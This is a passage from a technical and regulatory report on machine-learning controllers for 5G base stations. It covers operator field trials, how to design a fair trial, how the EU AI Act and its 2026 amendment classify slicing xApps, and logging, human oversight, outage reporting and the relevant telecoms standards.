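The largest reported gains come from software inside the base station. Ericsson and T-Mobile are testing a neural scheduler with link adaptation on live 5G traffic in the United States. A press release carried by RF Globalnet (2026) reports nearly 10% better spectral efficiency and up to 15% more downlink throughput than rule-based methods, with live results that match earlier tests. *AT&T and Ericsson boost Cloud RAN performance with AI-native software* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog) reports gains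 of up to 20% from learned link adaptation in an AT&T proof of concept. Ericsson began selling its first "AI in RAN" features in the second quarter of 2026, according to TelecomLead's *Ericsson Launches AI in RAN Software to Boost 5G Performance*.

Other controllers are rApps, which work more slowly. In early 2026, the Japanese operator KDDI tested an Ericsson rApp that manages uplink interference across about 1,500 5G cells and 1,300 4G cells. The rApp adjusted only the cells that carried most of the traffic. Average throughput rose by 3.1% on 5G and 9.6% on 4G, according to TelecomDrive's *Ericsson, KDDI succeed in AI uplink optimization field trial*. AT&T claimed the first deployment of a third-party rApp in a live production network, according to Sbeglia Nin (2025), *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform*. Swisscom is more cautious, starting with three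 Ericsson rApps that detect or explain faults and leaving one for antenna tilt to the second phase. In 2026, Ericsson described its rApps there as approaching full integration into the commercial network.

It is hard to tell whether any of these products uses reinforcement learning, because the companies describe them as using AI, neural networks that predict radio conditions, or a learning algorithm, and these descriptions would also fit a model trained on labelled examples. Ericsson's older trials in Spain and Switzerland remain the clearest public cases of reinforcement learning in commercial networks, and both adjusted settings that change slowly. None of the newer announcements concerns an xApp that divides PRBs among slices.

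Operators also still set many parameters by hand, including those for cell reselection, which determines the cell a phone chooses. *Cells on Autopilot* (Illian, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small reinforcement learning agent outperformed conventional adjustments by up to 167% in a study with real-world data. The gains the operators report from live networks are all far smaller, though the measures differ.

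### A convincing field trial

A field trial needs a fair comparison, but published results rarely describe one. In Málaga, Ericsson adjusted 127 of 267 cells and used the rest as a benchmark. But tilting an antenna changes the interference in neighbouring cells, so some of the benchmark cells were affected too. It would be better to divide the city into separate clusters and randomly choose each day which ones use the learned controller. One group of clusters should run a simple threshold rule, since such a rule beat FAROS.

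Detecting a small gain in a live network takes a lot of data. If a cell's daily throughput varies by 10% for reasons unrelated to the controller, an 80% chance of detecting a 3% gain requires about 175 cell-days with the controller and another 175 without it. A hundred cells could supply this data in four days, but the same weather and football matches would affect them all, so several weeks would be safer.

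For the crane, the main results should be the number of control intervals in which its slice missed the delay limit, the longest unbroken run of misses, and the number of lost connections, rather than average throughput. The trial should report these separately for each cell and for the busiest hours, along with every intervention by the guard and every return to the old settings. The other xApps should be running, and the policy should stay frozen for several months to show whether its performance declines.

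The great advantage of a live network over a laboratory is its size. If 1,000 cells ran the controller for 30 days without losing a critical connection, the trial would cover 82 cell-years of operation. Dividing three by that total, a standard rule for tests with no failures, would let the operator be 95% confident that the loss rate is below one in 27 cell-years. This would easily support a claim of at most one loss a year, but only for cells like those in the trial, few of which would have conditions such as a crane behind a wall of containers.

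The operator should also publish the simulator's prediction before the trial begins. If the simulator predicts a 12% gain and the measured gain is 4%, engineers will know how much to discount its next prediction.

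## What law and network operations require, and which methods supply it

After a successful field trial, an operator must still satisfy regulators, auditors and network monitoring staff who took no part in it. In the European Union, the newest requirements come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. Most of these duties apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Whether a slicing xApp is high-risk depends on who runs it, what it is for, and what happens when it fails.

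### When a controller counts as a safety component

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its second point covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (SpringLex, 2024).

Recital 55, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, defines critical digital infrastructure using a list in an earlier directive on critical entities. The list includes providers of public communications networks, so a national mobile operator can qualify. But the operator must also have been formally designated as a critical entity, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. The same xApp falls outside the category in the network of an operator without this designation. Operators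 don't have to tell vendors whether they have been designated, and can demand compliance in the contract either way.

If the port with the remotely controlled crane runs its own private 5G network, the xApp that serves the crane is therefore probably outside Annex III, even though a lost command could kill someone. If the crane's maker supplied the controller as a safety component of the crane, machinery law could apply instead.

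*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026 and rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second criterion can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

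The amendment also excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, service efficiency or automation, and most vendors would describe an xApp this way. However, the next paragraph of the law makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so an operator can't exclude an xApp just by calling it an optimizer.

*Recital 55* further narrows safety components to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure can function without. A fire alarm in a data centre is the standard example. An xApp can meet the last condition because a base station can keep working with a fixed division of PRBs.

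The European Commission has not finished its guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems. It published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, two months before the law changed. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

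### Three xApps under the test

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, puts systems that optimize a network or predict its load outside the high-risk category. An ordinary slicing xApp appears to fit this exclusion. The exclusion holds if the xApp's three slices carry only video, web traffic and readings from parking sensors, because its failure then endangers nobody.

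The answer may change if one slice carries emergency calls or a machine's commands. A policy that gives this slice no PRBs can endanger someone, which is the consequence the July amendment describes. McCann FitzGerald reads the draft guidelines more narrowly, as requiring direct protection of the infrastructure's physical integrity. On that reading, the slicing xApp would stay outside. But guidelines cannot override the text of the law, and these predate the exception for dangerous failures. An operator would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading before finding out which slice carries its emergency calls.

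An energy-saving xApp that puts idle cells on standby has the same commercial purpose. In a city, its failure would rarely endanger anyone, because neighbouring cells usually cover the gap and a phone that finds no cell of its own operator can place an emergency call through another network. In a valley with a single cell, a wrong decision could leave people unable to call for help. Metere and colleagues calculated the probability that a user finds no service under their energy-saving xApp, and that figure would be useful evidence here. An operator could also prevent the xApp from switching off any cell that is the only one covering an area.

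An xApp that reserves PRBs for emergency calls has the clearest case for being high-risk, because its intended purpose is to protect people. *Recital 55* covers the health and safety of persons as well as physical integrity, and the new definition mentions only persons and property. The fact that the xApp protects callers and not the base station should therefore not exclude it. A designated operator that runs this xApp in its public network should expect the high-risk rules to apply.

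The draft examples for other infrastructure suggest how doubtful cases may be decided. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not, because it doesn't trigger changes itself. By that standard, an xApp that commands the base station is closer to high-risk than an rApp whose suggestions an engineer approves. The European Commission also doesn't classify a tool that forecasts electricity demand as high-risk, reasoning that other systems handle the core safety functions. The examples are not always consistent. A tool that detects anomalies in a power grid to support decisions is high-risk, but one that detects them for a human to check is not.

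The reasoning about separate safety functions also applies to run-time guards. If an independent guard reserves eight PRBs for the emergency slice whatever the xApp commands, the operator can argue that the xApp's failure would not endanger callers. The guard then performs the safety function, but if it is a single comparison written by engineers, it is probably not an AI system, because the Act does not cover software that only executes rules people have defined. SafeSlice's guard relies on a learned latency model, so it could be both an AI system and a safety component. Operators therefore have another, legal reason to prefer the simplest guard that works.

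A base station is also radio equipment, which could have been another reason to classify its learned components as high-risk. The July amendment largely removes this possibility. Products no longer meet the condition for high-risk classification on this basis if they need outside assessment only because of spectrum use or interference, with no effect on health and safety.

### What the high-risk rules demand of an xApp

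The amendment did not change Articles 12 to 15, so their older text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* is still current. European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require the provider and the deployer, here the vendor and the operator, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

A useful log for an xApp would record the KPIs it received, the action it proposed, the action that reached the base station, and the policy version. That is roughly 100 numbers per decision. At 4 bytes per number and two decisions a second, one cell produces 69 megabytes a day, or about 12.6 gigabytes in six months. A thousand cells would need 12.6 terabytes, which is cheap to store. Storage cost therefore hardly justifies keeping only hourly averages, which would hide the fact that a slice received nothing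 for ten seconds.

Article 13 requires the xApp to be transparent enough that the operator, as deployer, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and robustness, the circumstances in which it may become dangerous, and how to collect its logs. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output. The article does not require SHAP scores, decision trees or an explanation of each action. A clearly defined operating domain and honest test results would satisfy much of the article, and a readable policy would make the rest easier to meet.

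Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They need to understand its limits, notice anomalies, avoid trusting it automatically, override it, and stop it in a safe state. Stopping it in a safe state requires somebody to decide beforehand what that state is for a radio cell.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must withstand faults and inconsistencies, and the article suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this purpose. It must also withstand attacks such as poisoned training data or inputs crafted to cause mistakes. If the system keeps learning in service, the developer must limit the risk that biased outputs distort later training. Guards, fallbacks and proofs of robustness all provide evidence of compliance with this article, but a post-hoc explanation provides almost none.

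What counts as "appropriate" is still undecided. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards that would make such terms measurable were late. For critical infrastructure, the provider generally assesses its own compliance, with no outside body checking the documentation before the product goes on sale. A weak safety argument could therefore go unnoticed until an authority asks for it after an accident.

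An operator can also unintentionally become the provider, with the provider's duties, by changing a product's purpose, for example by using a slicing xApp sold for broadband to protect emergency calls. Under the amended Article 25, the vendor must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Operators planning such a use should check for this restriction before signing, because they may be unable to inspect a closed xApp without the vendor's help.

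### Who has a right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly harms them, such as refusing them a loan. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* shows that the article excludes systems listed under point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. Someone whose emergency call failed because an xApp gave the slice too few PRBs therefore has no right to an explanation under this article.

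For radio control, the Act requires information for the operator and records for the authorities. This weakens the common argument that controllers should be explainable because the law will soon require an explanation of each decision. Operators and authorities would usually learn more from a reconstruction of an incident than from a list of feature scores.

### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under product law through Annex I. The Commission must also add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules that would cover a crane by 2 August 2028.

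Systems already in use before the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully installed one copy in November 2027 could keep selling the same design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

It is unclear whether retraining a controller every month counts as a significant change, since the architecture and inputs may stay the same while every weight changes. If it doesn't count, an operator could replace everything the xApp has learned and keep the exemption. If it does, the exemption might last only until the next update. The second reading fits the engineering evidence better, since Zangooei and colleagues found that properties which held at one point in training could fail later.

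### Duties that apply to every network

Other laws focus less on how a controller works. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers public communications network providers of any size. Its incident rules apply even without an attacker, because an incident includes any event that compromises the availability of a service. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people.

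The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report, due within a month of the notification, must give the likely root cause. Suppose an xApp starts giving the low-latency slice too few resources across a region at 2 a.m. on Monday, and the operator notices at 6 a.m. The early warning is due by 6 a.m. on Tuesday, when engineers may know only that the service failed. For the final report, they must determine whether the likely cause was the policy, the measurements, another xApp or a fault in the base station.

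The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, requires member states to ensure that callers can reach 112 free of charge and that providers take all necessary measures to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted. A well-explained policy does not excuse a provider that breaks this rule. The directive already applies, and it gives operators a better reason to install a guard than anything in the AI Act.

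The United States relies on outage reporting. A mobile operator must notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering an outage of at least 30 minutes that potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes. It must then file an initial report within 72 hours and a final one within 30 days. Outages that could affect a 911 call centre have their own reporting triggers, and the operator must also warn the centre quickly.

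The threshold suits the failure of a switch or a fibre better than a bad slicing decision. A single cell serving 500 people would have to fail for 30 hours to reach 900,000 user-minutes, although 60 such cells running the same faulty policy would reach it in half an hour. The usual count for mobile networks also starts with the number of disabled cell sites, so a cell that stays on air while the xApp starves one slice might add nothing to the total, even though the people in that slice have lost service.

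### What the technical standards require

Telecoms standards bodies publish both specifications and technical reports, and vendors sometimes cite the reports as if they were rules. In a specification, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A technical report usually records an analysis or options for later work.

The O-RAN Alliance's main document on machine learning, *AI/ML workflow description and requirements*, is a technical report, although its title mentions requirements. It contains O-RAN's rule that training comes before deployment, and it describes how to monitor a deployed model and replace or retrain it when performance drops. It doesn't specify how many failures are acceptable in a test.

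3GPP, the body that writes the specifications for 4G and 5G, sets requirements for managing learned models in TS 28.105. The requirements cover how a management system requests training and testing, receives performance results, and activates or deactivates a model. An operator can use these functions to run a release process, but must set its own threshold for passing a model. 3GPP's study TR 28.908 discusses explainability, robustness and fairness as parts of trustworthy machine learning. Another study, TR 38.843, describes switching from a learned function back to a conventional one, mainly for tasks shared between the phone and the base station.

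ETSI, the European telecoms standards institute, has published baseline security requirements for AI systems as TS 104 223. The differences in wording are revealing:

| Subject | Wording in TS 104 223 |
|---|---|
| Testing | Developers *shall* test every system they release as part of a security assessment |
| Logging | Operators *shall* log system and user actions |
| Monitoring | Operators *should* analyse the logs for drift and unexpected behaviour |
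| Explainability | Developers *should* make outputs easy for people to assess, for example by making them explainable or interpretable |

The requirements are general enough to apply equally to a chatbot and an xApp, and they concern security more than safe radio control.

The interface specifications are more useful on fallback. Under O-RAN's architecture, a base station should keep providing service when the near-real-time RIC fails, though it may lose the functions that only the RIC provides. For some decisions, the base station can pause a procedure and request instructions from the RIC, with a timer that limits the wait. Engineers still have to test the transition, because the xApp's last command may be a bad one, and the base station may keep applying it.

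An operator must also set the safety limit somewhere that survives a restart of the near-real-time RIC. Policies that guide the RIC through the A1 interface don't survive one, and O-RAN's A1 specification describes them as temporary and not critical to traffic. If the eight-PRB minimum existed only as an A1 policy, a restart could remove it.

3GPP's configuration model has a better tool, which lets an operator set a minimum, a maximum and a dedicated share of radio resources for a slice or group of slices. Other slices can borrow the minimum when it is idle, but they can never use the dedicated share. In a cell with 50 PRBs, a dedicated share of 16% reserves eight. These settings work as a guard inside the base station, provided no xApp has permission to change them over E2.

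### Oversight at machine speed

Nobody could approve each action individually, though Article 14 might seem to require it. Suppose an engineer needs five seconds to read a proposed division of PRBs and check it against the state of the cell. At two decisions a second, ten proposals would arrive in that time, so each cell would need ten engineers on duty and a thousand cells would need 10,000. In the fastest loop, at one decision every 10 milliseconds, a single cell would need 500. Even with enough staff, the approvals would come too late to be useful, because the traffic would have changed before the command reached the base station.

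The Act doesn't demand this. It requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Only certain biometric identification systems need two people to confirm a result. For an xApp, people can control the things that change slowly: which policy runs, which limits the guard enforces, what triggers an alarm, and which settings the network returns to.

How fast a protection must act depends on how quickly the harm occurs. If an alarm sounds after one minute and an engineer takes five more to stop the xApp, the policy makes 720 further decisions in that cell. An emergency call may have failed long before then, so a limit on each command has to prevent such rapid harm. Automatic rollback can handle service that deteriorates over minutes, as in SlicePlanner. Engineers are best at noticing slower problems, such as a policy that performs a little worse every week.

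Alarms need careful design because there are so many decisions to monitor. A thousand cells make about 173 million a day, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a million would raise 173 false alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. Staff would soon learn to ignore it. Requiring five suspicious decisions in a row would remove most isolated errors but delay the alarm by 2.5 seconds. Errors caused by a lasting condition, such as a faulty sensor, would remain. The alarm should also count each slice and region separately, since a regional collapse in emergency calls was not visible in Optus's national total.

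Rollback needs the same preparation, because the previous policy may have passed its tests in last year's network, before the operator added antennas and another xApp. A fixed division of PRBs is a more predictable fallback, but it wastes spectrum and may fail when traffic surges. The operator should therefore test both in the current network, including the switch to each, and decide in advance which one each alarm triggers.

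Critics may reasonably object that this leaves people responsible for thousands of actions they never saw. Someone who can only press a stop button has little control if pressing it puts the network in an unknown state or if nobody notices when to press it. Oversight of this kind is meaningful only if the limits work without human help, the staff have practised the fallback, and the operator has authorised them to use it without first proving that the xApp is at fault.

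### Matching the methods to the work

An operator needs different evidence at different times. Before a release, engineers can spend days on proofs and simulations. During an incident, they need the last few minutes of records and a working fallback. Explanations are most useful in the hours and weeks afterwards. The same test results and records go into an assurance case for the auditor.

| Need | Methods that meet it | Evidence they leave | Gaps |
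|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a release | Tests by a separate team, a staged field trial, proofs of chosen properties, review of a readable policy | Test reports, counterexamples, proofs with their input ranges, the exact policy version | No agreed pass mark; no published proof for a full slicing xApp |
| Watch it live | Guard on each command, alarms for each slice, drift monitoring, automatic rollback | Blocked commands, alarms, rollbacks and their times | No safe action in some overloads; false alarms; conflicts between xApps |
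| Diagnose a fault | Complete logs, replay in a simulator, readable rules, post-hoc explanations as leads | A reproduced fault and the experiment that identified its cause | No trial of explanations with network engineers; the simulator may respond differently from the network |
| Justify it to an auditor | Assurance case supported by guard tests, proofs and operating records | Claims, assumptions, known doubts and the evidence for each claim | High-risk guidelines still in draft; late standards; bias towards favourable evidence |
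| Report an outage | Synchronized logs, counts of affected users for each slice, a practised reporting process | Start and end times, number of people affected, root cause | The first deadline may come before the diagnosis; thresholds can miss the failure of a single slice |
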